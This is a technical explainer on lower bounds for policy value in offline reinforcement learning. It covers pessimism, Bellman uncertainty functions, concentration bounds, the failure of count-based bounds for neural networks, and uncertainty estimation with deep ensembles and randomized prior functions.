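# Neural-network uncertainty estimates and guaranteed bounds on value

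## Value functions, uncertainty and why a bound is wanted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. A policy's value is the reward it collects on average. One has to estimate this value from data, usually with a neural network in large problems.

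Some purposes require more than an estimate of value. They require a lower bound that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. In a problem with a few hundred states, ordinary statistics can provide this bound from counts of how often each action occurs in each state. Getting one is harder with neural networks. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) states that the literature offered many "uncertainty estimation techniques" for neural networks, but that none was principled enough to guarantee such a bound. That assessment is now six years old, and what guarantees can honestly be reported today depends on how far it still holds.

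### States, policies and values

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and an expected reward r(s,a) for each action a in each state s. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as a reward now.

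The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The action-value function Q^π(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is 100. This range already gives a lower bound of 0, so a method is useful only if it can improve on that. Some theoretical papers use a fixed number of steps H instead of a discount, so values lie between 0 and H.

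Most algorithms compute values with the Bellman backup, which sets the value of a state and action to the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

(B^π Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π takes there. Q^π is the only function that the backup leaves unchanged. For any other function Q, the gap between Q and its backup is the Bellman error. This error can be small even when Q is far from Q^π. Suppose an estimate is too high by 10 at every state and action. Its backup is too high by 10γ, so with γ = 0.99 the Bellman error is 0.1.

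In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of transitions and cannot collect more. Each transition records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, names healthcare, autonomous driving and recommender systems as fields where running an unqualified policy is too risky or too expensive. Records often already exist, such as patient files or logs of human driving. But the agent doesn't know the true transition probabilities, so it cannot compute the Bellman backup. It instead uses an empirical backup, which replaces the true expectations with averages from the dataset. The two nearly agree when the dataset holds thousands of examples of an action. When it holds one or none, the estimate depends on chance or on whatever the network extrapolates, and *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how such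 errors can spread through later backups to other states.

### A thousand actions

Estimates can mislead a decision-maker even when no neural network is involved. Buckman and colleagues show this with a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the only decision is which action to take. There are 1,000 actions, and each gives a reward of either 0 or 1. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 pulls of it. The other 999 each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset contains one pull of each.

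The obvious strategy of taking the action with the highest average reward almost always picks an action that pays 1% of the time, despite overwhelming evidence in the data for one that pays 99% of the time. The good action's average will be about 0.99, and it will be below 1 with probability 1 − 2×10⁻⁴⁴, since one failure in 10,000 pulls is enough. About ten of the 999 bad actions will have paid on their only pull, giving each an average of exactly 1. The chance that none of them paid is about 4 in 100,000.

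Now compute a lower bound for each action and take the action with the highest one. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent bounded rewards can stray from its mean, gives

lower bound = average − √( ln(2 × 1000/δ) / 2n )

The factor of 1,000 ensures that all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1−δ. With δ = 0.05, the amount subtracted is 0.023 for the good action and 2.3 for each of the others.

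| Actions | Pulls of each | Average reward | Lower bound | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good action | 10,000 | about 0.99 | about 0.97 | 0.99 |
| About ten lucky bad actions | 1 | 1 | below 0, so 0 | 0.01 |
| The remaining bad actions | 1 | 0 | below 0, so 0 | 0.01 |

The good action wins, and it would lose only if its average over 10,000 pulls came out near zero.

Each average is an unbiased estimate of its action's mean, but picking the highest introduces bias. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace this bias to a correlation between the choice and the error, which both depend on the same data. The averages for the actions with the fewest pulls vary the most, so they tend to supply the maximum. If every action had a true mean of zero, the chosen action would still look good, and it would probably be one that had rarely been tried.

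Buckman and colleagues concede that the example may look contrived, but reply that choosing a policy in a problem with many states resembles choosing an action in the bandit, with far more options. One of their own test problems, a grid of only 64 squares with four moves, has 4⁶⁴ deterministic policies, about 3×10³⁸. Real datasets also tend to come from a few similar policies, such as those of human experts, which leaves nearly all the others in the position of the 999. The reply seems right, except that policies share states, so evidence about one often bears on another, whereas the bandit's actions have nothing in common.

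### Overestimates cost more than underestimates

The same paper has a general result behind the example. Somebody wants the choice x with the highest true score f(x), but can see only an estimated score f̂(x), and takes the choice that maximises the estimate. The regret is the true score of the best choice, x*, minus the true score of the choice taken. It satisfies

regret ≤ min over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }

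The minimum is small as long as there is one good choice that the estimate does not rate much too low, but the maximum is small only if the estimate rates no choice much too high. A single large overestimate can therefore do great harm, while underestimates do harm only when they affect every good choice.

In the bandit, plain averages give a minimum close to zero and a maximum of 0.99, which is the amount by which a lucky bad action is overestimated. The actual regret is 0.98, so the inequality is nearly exact. Using lower bounds instead makes the maximum at most zero (with 95% probability) and the minimum about 0.023. This works only if the amount subtracted differs between actions. Subtracting the same constant from every estimate would lower the maximum and raise the minimum by that constant, and the ranking would not change.

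Choosing the policy with the best lower bound is called pessimism, and it is not always the best way to choose. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared three rules for bandits with a fixed dataset, which pick the action with the highest average, the highest lower bound or the highest upper bound. The three are equally good, up to a logarithmic factor, in their worst case over all problems with a given number of pulls of each action. Pessimism can lose when the data contain many pulls of every bad action and hardly any of the good ones, because the highest lower bound then belongs to a bad action and the highest upper bound to a good one. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule does best on every problem.

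Their analysis does give a reason to lean towards pessimism. Pessimism needs plenty of data on only one good action, whereas the rule that takes the highest average also needs plenty of data on all the worse actions. When the well-sampled actions are a random subset of k actions, the regret bound for pessimism beats the one for optimism with probability at least 1 − 1/k. This probability is at least 99.9% for a thousand actions, but it can be as low as 50% for two. Logged data usually come from people who were trying to do well, which should help pessimism further. The objection concerns only the choice of an action. Anyone who has to state the least a policy will achieve needs a lower bound, whichever rule picked the policy.

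Offline learning thus makes the most direct use of value bounds, but they have other uses. An agent that can still experiment often instead tries the action with the highest upper bound, because a wrong guess produces the data that correct it. The penalty that Jin and colleagues subtract is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign flipped. Value bounds are also used in safety checks. In conservative policy improvement, a new policy replaces the one in service only if its value is guaranteed to be higher. The bound has to be right in this case, because an error of a factor of two can put a worse policy into service, while the same error in an exploration bonus may only waste some trials.

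### What an uncertainty number can mean

The bandit has two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. A single pull of the good action pays 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and no amount of data will change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, in this case of the action's true mean. After 10,000 pulls, the average has a standard error of about 0.001, and further pulls would shrink it. A value is already an average over outcomes, so a bound on value has to account for epistemic uncertainty. The randomness of outcomes affects the bound indirectly, since noisier rewards take more data to average out.

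Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can fail, using an example that fits offline learning. An input can be 0 or 1, and the training data contain only 0. A single hidden flip of a fair coin determines the label at 1 and has no effect on the labels at 0. The label at 1 remains just as uncertain however many examples one adds at 0, but one observation at 1 would settle it. Similarly, if a hospital's doctors never prescribe a drug, another million of their records will not reveal its effect without some further assumption linking it to the drugs they do prescribe.

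The label "epistemic" also doesn't specify which quantity a method measures. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found researchers using it for quantities based on variance, information and data density, which can disagree.

Suppose, then, that somebody reports a "95% lower bound" on a value. There are at least three things the 95% could mean.

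It could be a confidence bound, which holds with the stated probability over the draw of the data, for any true value the assumptions allow. If the dataset were collected many times with the true value fixed, a 95% bound would be correct at least 95% of the time. Suppose an action pays 0 or 1 and the dataset contains one pull of it. A valid 95% lower bound on the action's mean is 0 if the pull paid nothing and 0.05 if it paid. This bound is wrong only if the true mean is below 0.05 and the pull pays, and an action with such a mean pays less than 5% of the time. Buckman and colleagues ask for this kind of guarantee, but for the backup at every state and action at once.

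The bound could be the lower end of a Bayesian credible interval. To compute one, we start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible truths, update it on the data to get a posterior, and report a range that holds 95% of the posterior. The guarantee holds on average over the prior. With a prior that treats all means between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the single pull gives a lower bound of 0.22 if it paid and 0.025 if it did not. Over a population of actions whose means are spread evenly, these bounds are right 95% of the time. For the bad actions in the bandit, whose true mean is 0.01, both bounds are too high, so they are wrong every time. A prior that put more weight on poor actions would do better, but we would have to know to choose it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that credible intervals do not guarantee coverage for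 each possible truth, where coverage is the frequency with which an interval contains the true quantity. Credible and confidence intervals come to agree given plenty of data and a correct, well-behaved model, but a rarely tried action has little data.

An uncertainty estimate can also be a score with no probability attached. One example is the spread of predictions from five networks trained on the same data, which is often larger on unfamiliar inputs. Other methods directly measure how much an input differs from the training data. Haußmann and colleagues place ensembles of networks, along with approximate Bayesian networks, among the methods that rely on empirical validation and heuristic calibration. Such a score may still rank actions well enough to choose between them. Even choosing by the faulty credible bounds above would have given the right action in the bandit, since the good action's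 bound is about 0.99. The problem arises when someone subtracts 1.64 standard deviations from the five networks' average and calls the result a 95% lower bound. The 95% comes from the normal distribution, and it applies only if the networks' errors around the true value follow that distribution, with the same standard deviation as the five predictions.

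## Writing down the guarantee a value bound needs

In the bandit, an action's value is its mean reward, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds it directly. This doesn't work with many states, because a policy's value also depends on which states its actions lead to, and the dataset may not contain a single complete run of the policy. Buckman and colleagues therefore bound the error of one empirical backup at each state and action, then add up these errors over the states the policy visits.

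### The error of one backup

Let r_D(s,a) be the average reward that the dataset D records for action a in state s, and let P_D hold the observed frequencies of the next states. Their true counterparts are r and P. Let v be any function that gives each state a number between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The true backup of v is r + γPv, where Pv is the average of v over the next states, and the empirical backup is r_D + γP_D v. A Bellman uncertainty function u depends only on the dataset, and with probability at least 1−δ it has to satisfy

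u(s,a) ≥ |(r + γPv)(s,a) − (r_D + γP_D v)(s,a)| for every s and a, every policy and every v

This is a confidence bound over the random draw of the dataset. Buckman and colleagues assume that the state-action pairs in the dataset were drawn independently from one distribution. They acknowledge that real datasets usually consist of whole trajectories, which would greatly complicate the analysis.

The inequality has to hold at every state and action at once. If u were right with probability 95% at each state-action pair, it would be wrong at about 13 pairs on average in a problem with 256. A search for high values would favour the overestimates among those errors, as in the bandit.

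The guarantee has to hold for every policy because the search may return any of them. In the formula above, the policy matters only through v, which may be a different function for each policy. If the guarantee holds for every v, it holds regardless of how v was chosen. This is convenient because algorithms compute v from the same dataset, but it is also the hardest part to achieve.

### From one backup to a policy's value

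Let A^π be the matrix that averages over the actions π takes in each state. The product A^πP_D then gives the probability of moving from one state to another under π, according to the dataset. The value uncertainty of π is

μ^π = (I − γA^πP_D)⁻¹ A^πu = A^πu + γ(A^πP_D)A^πu + γ²(A^πP_D)²A^πu + …

The first term is the uncertainty in the starting state, the next is the discounted uncertainty one step later, and so on. Each row of the inverse matrix lists the discounted number of visits to every state and sums to 1/(1−γ). Computing μ^π is thus the same as computing a value function with the uncertainty as the reward.

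Suppose γ = 0.99 and u is 20 in one poorly known state and 0 elsewhere. A policy that visits this state once, after ten steps, has a value uncertainty of 20 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 18. If the policy instead stays there after arriving, its value uncertainty is about 1,800.

The sum bounds the error in value for a simple reason. The true value function v^π satisfies the true Bellman equation, and the estimate v_D^π satisfies the empirical one. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the error in a state has two parts. One is the error of a single empirical backup applied to v^π, which is at most A^πu. The other is γ times the average error in the next states, which splits in the same way. Continuing forever gives

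|v_D^π − v^π| ≤ μ^π

in every state, so v_D^π − μ^π is a lower bound on the policy's value. It is also computable, because the visits in μ^π come from the dataset's own transition frequencies.

An algorithm can build this in by subtracting αu from each backup, where α is between 0 and 1. Buckman and colleagues prove that the regret of the policy with the highest resulting estimate then satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

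regret ≤ min over π of { [v* − v^π] + (1+α)μ^π } + (1−α) × max over π of μ^π

where v* is the value of the best policy and all values are averages over the starting states. With α = 0 the algorithm trusts its estimates, and the guarantee is weak if even one policy is uncertain, as nearly always happens. With α = 1 the maximum disappears. One good policy with low uncertainty is then enough, though its uncertainty counts twice. Take a dataset with a few expert trajectories and a great many random ones. A program that imitates the dataset will behave more and more randomly as the random part grows, while the pessimistic algorithm should go on behaving much like the expert.

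### A guarantee for one value function only

Jin and colleagues require less. They work with a fixed number of steps H, and their algorithm starts at the last step and moves backwards. At step h it applies the empirical backup to the value estimate V̂ that it has just computed for step h+1, subtracts a penalty Γ_h, cuts the result off at 0 and at the largest possible value, and takes the best action in each state. They call the penalty an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1−δ,

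Γ_h(s,a) ≥ |(empirical backup of V̂)(s,a) − (true backup of V̂)(s,a)| for every s, a and h

Unlike with u, only one function per step appears here, the V̂ that the algorithm uses. The regret is then at most twice the sum of the penalties at the states and actions the optimal policy would visit in the true environment.

This weaker condition also gives a lower bound on the value of the policy that the algorithm returns. Once the penalty is subtracted, the estimate at the last step is no higher than the true reward. The estimate one step earlier is no higher than the true backup of that last-step estimate, so it is no higher than the true value either. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the starting state. Comparing several policies requires the broader guarantee, or a separate one for each policy.

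The empirical backup in this definition can be any regression, including a neural network. The definition is therefore the more promising target for networks, but it doesn't specify how to find Γ_h. V̂ also depends on the data, which matters a good deal.

### What visit counts give on a small grid

In a problem with few states, counts supply a candidate for u. Fix v and consider a pair (s,a) with n visits in the dataset. The empirical backup is the average of n independent numbers r + γv(s′), one for each visit. Each lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and their expectation is the true backup. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average misses its expectation by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²(1−γ)²). Allowing each of the |S||A| pairs an equal share of δ and solving for t gives

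u(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) × √( ln(2|S||A|/δ) / 2n )

or simply 1/(1−γ) where that is smaller.

An 8×8 grid with four moves per square has 256 pairs. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.23. If every pair is visited equally often, the value uncertainty is 100 times the one-step bound.

| Visits to each pair | Bound on one backup | Bound on a policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.5 | 2,149 |
| 781 | 7.7 | 769 |
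| 46,000 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 4.6 million | 0.1 | 10 |

No value in this problem can exceed 100, so the first three rows give no information about a policy's value. Reducing the uncertainty to 10 in this 64-square problem takes about 1.2 billion transitions.

Much of this is slack in the method. Hoeffding's inequality allows for next states whose values jump between 0 and 100, which rarely happens, and the sum assumes that it happens at every step. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance instead of the full range. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses Bernstein penalties and proves that the number of transitions needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as 1/((1−γ)³ε²). Earlier analyses with Hoeffding penalties needed 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²). With γ = 0.99, the ratio is 10,000. Part of the saving comes from using all the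 data in every backup. The paper also shows that no method can improve on the exponent of 3, apart from logarithmic factors.

These results are recent and cover the easiest case. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers settled the fundamental limits for finite problems only very recently, and only for several of the major models. Complete and sharp results still exist only in relatively basic settings.

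Buckman and colleagues ran experiments on an 8×8 grid with γ = 0.99, and their uncertainty-aware algorithm did better than imitation, plain averages and a method that stays close to the data. But they absorbed all the bound's constants into α, which they set to 1 after a manual search. This appears to make the penalty 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 visits, whereas the derivation gives 21.5. Their largest dataset had 200,000 transitions, an average of 781 per state-action pair, and the derived bound would still have been vacuous. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty of this shape ranks policies well, but it did not use the guarantee. Elsewhere in the paper, they object to tuning α because it requires trying policies in the environment, which offline learning forbids.

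### Hoeffding's inequality covers one v, not all of them

The derivation also proves less than the definition requires. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a v fixed before seeing the data, but the definition also includes functions chosen afterwards.

Suppose an action leads to one of a million equally likely next states, each state has four actions, and the dataset contains 100 visits to this state-action pair. All rewards are zero. Let v be 1/(1−γ) on the next states that appear in those 100 visits and 0 everywhere else. The empirical backup averages v over only the states where it is high, and gives 0.99/(1−γ). The true backup averages over all million states and gives at most 0.0001/(1−γ). The error is 0.99/(1−γ), while the Hoeffding bound is 0.31/(1−γ). Such a v exists for every dataset, so the bound fails every time instead of just 5% of the time.

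A sensible algorithm is unlikely to produce a v this extreme, but value estimates do tend to be high in states where the data happened to look good, and the next backup reuses the same data.

The gap does not matter when a single policy is fixed in advance. The argument that leads from u to μ^π applies the backup only to v^π, the true value function, which does not depend on the data, so the Hoeffding bound holds for that policy as it stands. When the policy is chosen using the data, as in offline learning, the bound has to hold for all candidate policies simultaneously, which the derivation does not show.

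The most direct of several repairs is to cover every v. The error of a backup is a linear function of v plus a constant, so its size is largest at some v that gives each state the value 0 or 1/(1−γ). The grid has 2⁶⁴ such functions. Dividing δ among them as well raises the logarithm from 9.2 to 53.6. The one-step bound at 100 visits then rises from 21.5 to 51.8, and the visits needed for a value uncertainty of 10 rise from 4.6 million to 27 million. In general, covering every v loosens the bound by a factor of about √|S|, which Buckman and colleagues give as their reason for not bounding the transition frequencies themselves. In the example with a million states, each pair would need about 350,000 visits before the bound improved on the trivial one.

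If the value estimate is certain to be in some smaller class of functions, it is enough to cover that class with a finite list, so that every function in the class is close to one on the list. Jin and colleagues do this for their linear method. They warn that the penalty becomes too large when the list has to be long, as one would expect for a big neural network.

Their alternative is to split the dataset and use a fresh part for each backup. The value estimate then comes from other data, so it counts as fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. However, each backup uses only a fraction of the data. On the grid, reducing an initial error of 100 to 1 takes about 460 backups. Splitting the data that many ways would widen the bound by a factor of about 21, whereas covering every v widens it by a factor of only 2.4. Splitting widens the bound less when there are a great many states.

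Li and colleagues use a leave-one-out argument instead of splitting the data. They compare the value estimate with a second estimate computed without the data from the state in question. The second estimate is independent of those data and close enough to the first that the bound carries over to the first. Their proof relies on a finite table of states.

### Why the counts fail for neural networks

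Buckman and colleagues' 2020 claim about neural networks starts from this derivation. In a table, the entry for a state-action pair after an empirical backup is the average of that pair's own samples. When a network learns the backup, its output for a pair also depends on what it learned from all the other pairs. They conclude that counts are no longer meaningful and that concentration inequalities, such as Hoeffding's, no longer apply. They think the known techniques for networks capture only something like the intuitive notion of uncertainty.

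The number of visits to a state-action pair doesn't determine how well a network predicts there. The network may predict well at a pair with no visits because similar pairs have many, and it may predict badly at a pair with 100 visits because fitting other pairs moved its output away from the correct value. If the states are camera images, counts also barely distinguish between pairs, because almost every count is 0 or 1.

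However, the failure of one derivation does not rule out others. Concentration inequalities can apply to a whole class of functions, as in the covering argument above, and Jin and colleagues' definition allows any regression method. The claim is best read as a judgement of the methods available in 2020. The paper itself says that how to correctly compute a network's epistemic uncertainty is an open question.

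The constant function u(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) is always valid, because both backups lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ) and so cannot differ by more than that. But it gives a useless bound. With γ = 0.99, the value uncertainty is 10,000 for every policy, and the lower bound on value is 0.

The trivial function can still separate policies if one compares each with the policy that collected the data. Let π_D stand for the action frequencies in the dataset, and let TV(π, π_D) be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. This is the share of probability that π has moved to other actions. Only the moved share can make π more uncertain than π_D. For that share, the uncertainty of the next backup is at most 1/(1−γ), and the discounted uncertainty of everything afterwards is at most γ/(1−γ)². These add up to 1/(1−γ)². The penalty in each state is therefore

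TV(π, π_D) / (1−γ)²

In other words, the algorithm should stay near the data. Buckman and colleagues call such methods proximal, and argue that many of the deep offline methods of 2019 and 2020, including Conservative Q-Learning, are variants of this approach. They consider these methods a dead end because the penalty does not depend on how much data there is. A rarely chosen action keeps the same penalty even after a million visits, so the algorithm may miss the best policy even with infinite data.

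The constants make matters worse. With γ = 0.99, moving 1% of the probability in a state incurs a penalty of 100, which is the whole range of possible values, so at full strength the penalty reduces the method to imitation. In their experiments with networks, they again absorbed the constants into α and set it to 0.25. The proof doesn't cover a method changed in this way, though it can still work well in practice.

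### Three errors in a neural backup

A bound based on counts only has to account for the error from a finite sample. A network may also be unable to represent the true backup, or its training may stop before it finds the best fit. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines these errors separately. Suppose a network learns to predict r + γv(s′) from (s,a) by minimising the squared error. The true backup is then the function with the lowest expected loss, and a network's excess loss is the average squared distance between its output and the true backup.

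| Error | Definition | In a table of averages | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Excess loss of the best network in the class | None | A larger or better suited network |
| Sampling | Largest gap, over the class, between the loss on the dataset and the expected loss | The only error | More data |
| Optimisation | Training loss of the trained network minus the lowest training loss in the class | None | Longer or better training |

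The trained network's excess loss is at most the approximation error plus twice the sampling error plus the optimisation error. A guarantee for a neural backup therefore needs a limit on all three errors. More data will not reduce the approximation error of a network that is too small, and the training loss alone does not show how much lower it could have gone.

Many analyses set the optimisation error to zero. Jiao and colleagues describe complete analyses that include it, but these rely on a special architecture of parallel networks and a particular training method. Assuming zero error is unrealistic for reinforcement learning. In experiments, Buckman and colleagues needed about 250,000 training steps per backup to avoid divergence, whereas published work typically used fewer than 10,000. They also had to restart the network for each backup.

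Researchers have also tried to measure the errors separately. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, replaced parts of the algorithm with exact oracles to see which part caused the trouble, and found that larger networks made learning more stable. Van der Laan (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved bounds on value error for a method that recalibrates an existing value estimate, with separate terms for sampling, approximation and stopping after a finite number of backups. How much the recalibration helps still depends on the information in the original estimate and on how well the data cover the relevant states.

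Even a small excess loss does not provide a Bellman uncertainty function, because the loss is an average over the data distribution. An average squared error of 1 allows an error of 100 on one in 10,000 of the pairs in the data. A policy search might well find those pairs, and the policy may then visit them all the time.

A standard lemma shows what it takes to get from the average error to a value. In the form given by *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026), the average regret of the policy after K backups is at most

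2φ/(1−γ)² × (largest average error of any one backup) + 4γ^(K+1) R_max/(1−γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward and φ measures the mismatch between the data and the states that policies can reach. Suppose that the data match perfectly, so φ = 1, and ignore the second term, which vanishes as K grows. With γ = 0.99, a regret of at most 10 then requires an average error of no more than 0.0005 in each backup, for values of up to 100. The lemma also assumes that φ is finite, which rules out policies that leave the data support. Nobody knows φ or the approximation error in a practical problem, so a result of this kind explains why learning can succeed without giving a number that one could report.

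### Outside the data support

A better method cannot remove every obstacle. In Young's coin-flip example, the training data contain only the input 0, and a hidden flip determines the label at 1, which is outside the data support, so no method can learn that label from the data.

To turn it into a statement about confidence bounds, consider two environments that differ only in one action that the dataset cannot contain. In the good environment, this action gives a reward of 1 now and at every later step, so its value is 1/(1−γ). In the bad environment, it gives a reward of 0 at every step. Both environments produce datasets with the same probabilities. A valid 95% lower bound on the action's value has to be 0 in the bad environment at least 95% of the time. Since the bound depends only on the dataset, it is also 0 at least 95% of the time in the good environment. This remains true with more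 data of the same kind or a larger network.

The same argument limits the Bellman uncertainty function u. For the missing action, u must be at least the distance between the empirical backup and the true backup in both environments. The two true backups differ by 1/(1−γ), so with probability at least 1−2δ, u must be at least half of that, whatever the empirical backup is. The trivial function is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible.

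Young quantifies the example using the standard Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty, the information that the hidden fact carries about the label. The measure equals log 2, or one bit, until somebody observes the label at 1. In a noisy version, the label at 1 disagrees with the hidden flip 10% of the time. Data at 0 still provide no information, while the uncertainty after k observations at 1 is at most 0.6ᵏ nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). The measure is therefore incompatible with the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty.

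The edge of the data support is also less sharp in practice than in the definition, because a dataset can include a region in principle and still provide almost no information about it. Suppose the dataset does contain the input 1, but only once per million records on average. By one of Young's corollaries, at least a quarter of the initial uncertainty in the noisy version then remains after 780,000 records.

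Any useful bound outside the data support therefore rests on an assumption that links the unseen actions to the ones in the data. Suppose a hospital has records for a drug dose of 100 mg but none for 110 mg. If the average benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most 0.01 per milligram, a lower bound of 0.8 at 100 mg implies one of 0.7 at 110 mg. The proved penalties for linear models and very wide networks also depend on assumptions that link unseen actions to the data. A network that predicts the effect of 110 mg extrapolates by a rule too, determined by its architecture and training, but nobody has written that rule down or shown that it fits the drug. Calling the result a 95% bound requires stating such a rule and defending it on grounds other than the dataset, because the records at 100 mg would look the same whether the rule was true or false.

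## Estimating uncertainty with ensembles

How a network extrapolates depends partly on chance, because training starts from random weights. Networks that fit the records at 100 mg equally well may give different predictions for 110 mg. An ensemble is a set of such networks, trained separately on the same task. The spread of their predictions, called ensemble disagreement, is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Ideally, the networks agree where the data determine the answer and differ where the data leave it open.

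### The procedure

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the usual version, the deep ensemble. They train M networks of the same architecture, five by default, on the whole dataset. The networks differ only in their random initial weights and in the order in which training runs through the data. If μ_m(x) is the prediction of network m for the input x, the ensemble's estimate and its squared disagreement are

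μ(x) = (1/M) Σ μ_m(x)

disagreement²(x) = (1/M) Σ (μ_m(x) − μ(x))²

Each network also has a second output, which estimates the variance of the outcome. The average of these variances is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the disagreement between the networks is meant to capture the epistemic part. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and found that disagreement alone, from networks without the second output, gave poorer estimates of predictive uncertainty. Networks that learn values often have only the first output.

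The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, because they have beaten approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in several independent benchmarks. Their lead narrows if the individual networks are already well calibrated. But such benchmarks report averages over a test set, while a Bellman uncertainty function has to hold at every state and action. Agents also use ensembles of action-value networks inside the Bellman backup, which adds further problems, but the basic difficulties already appear in a single prediction.

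### One flip of a coin

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the dataset contains one trial of it, which gave 1. Networks flexible enough to fit the data will all output about 1 for this action. The standard deviation of their outputs is close to zero, but the estimate is too high by 0.5. Subtracting 1.64 standard deviations, or even 100, barely lowers the estimate.

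With 10,000 pulls in the dataset, the networks would all output about 0.5, and their disagreement would again be close to zero, even though the typical error would now be about 0.005, a hundredth of what it was with one pull.

The second output doesn't solve this. For a single observation y, a network with mean output μ and variance output σ² minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

Once μ equals y, the second term is zero and the first keeps falling as σ² shrinks. The network therefore predicts almost no noise, unless it generalises from other actions whose observed rewards vary.

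A bootstrap ensemble varies the data as well. Each network is trained on N records drawn at random, with replacement, from the N in the dataset, so some records appear several times and others not at all. This works well with plenty of data. If 50 of 100 pulls paid 1 and the rest paid 0, the averages of the resampled datasets have a standard deviation of 0.05, which is the correct standard error. The method fails when an action has been tried only once. If that pull paid 1, about 63% of the resampled datasets contain it, and the action's average is 1 in all of them, because resampling cannot produce a 0 that did not occur. The remaining networks have no record of the action and extrapolate from records of other actions.

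Resampling also reduces accuracy, because each network trains on only 63% of the distinct records. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their results worse, so they trained every network on all the data.

### Random priors and exact posteriors

There is a case in which an ensemble samples a Bayesian posterior exactly. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for a linear model, f(x) = xᵀθ, with Gaussian noise of known variance σ² in the targets. The prior for the weights is also Gaussian, with variance λ in each direction. Training each member takes three steps:

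1. Draw weights θ̃ from the prior.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every target yᵢ, which gives ỹᵢ.
3. Find the θ that minimises Σ(ỹᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + (σ²/λ)‖θ − θ̃‖².

The last term anchors each member to its own draw from the prior. The resulting θ is a random draw from the exact posterior, so the spread of many members is the posterior's spread.

In the coin example, we give the action's mean reward a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and set the noise variance to 0.25, which is correct for a fair coin. The model has one weight, and the third step gives θ = (4ỹ + θ̃)/5, where ỹ has mean 1 and variance 0.25, and θ̃ has mean 0 and variance 1. The members then have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45, the same as Bayes' rule gives, and the true value of 0.5 is now within one standard deviation of the mean. Removing the added noise reduces the standard deviation to 0.2,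 and removing the anchoring as well reduces it to zero.

This gives a credible interval, so its guarantee holds on average over the prior, and the user has to supply the noise variance. With neural networks, the result is no longer exact. Osband and colleagues recommend a variant in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a randomized prior function, a second network that keeps its random initial weights. The sum has to fit the data, so the members agree there, but elsewhere the fixed networks tend to make their predictions differ.

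The prior functions were meant to help agents explore. In an environment that has given no reward so far, a bootstrap ensemble may learn to predict zero in every state, including those the agent has never visited. The prior functions make some members predict high values for such states, which gives the agent a reason to try them. In the paper's experiments, this clearly beat ensembles without a prior, and it also beat anchoring the weights. Exploration may only require that the members differ, but a bound depends on how much they differ, and outside the data support that depends on how large the designer made the prior functions.

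*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) replaces the set of networks with a single network that takes a random index z as an extra input. Varying z while holding x fixed produces the spread in predictions. An ordinary ensemble is the special case where z is the member's number. The paper's own design, the epinet, adds a small network to a large one. The small network takes z and the large network's internal features as input and includes a fixed random prior.

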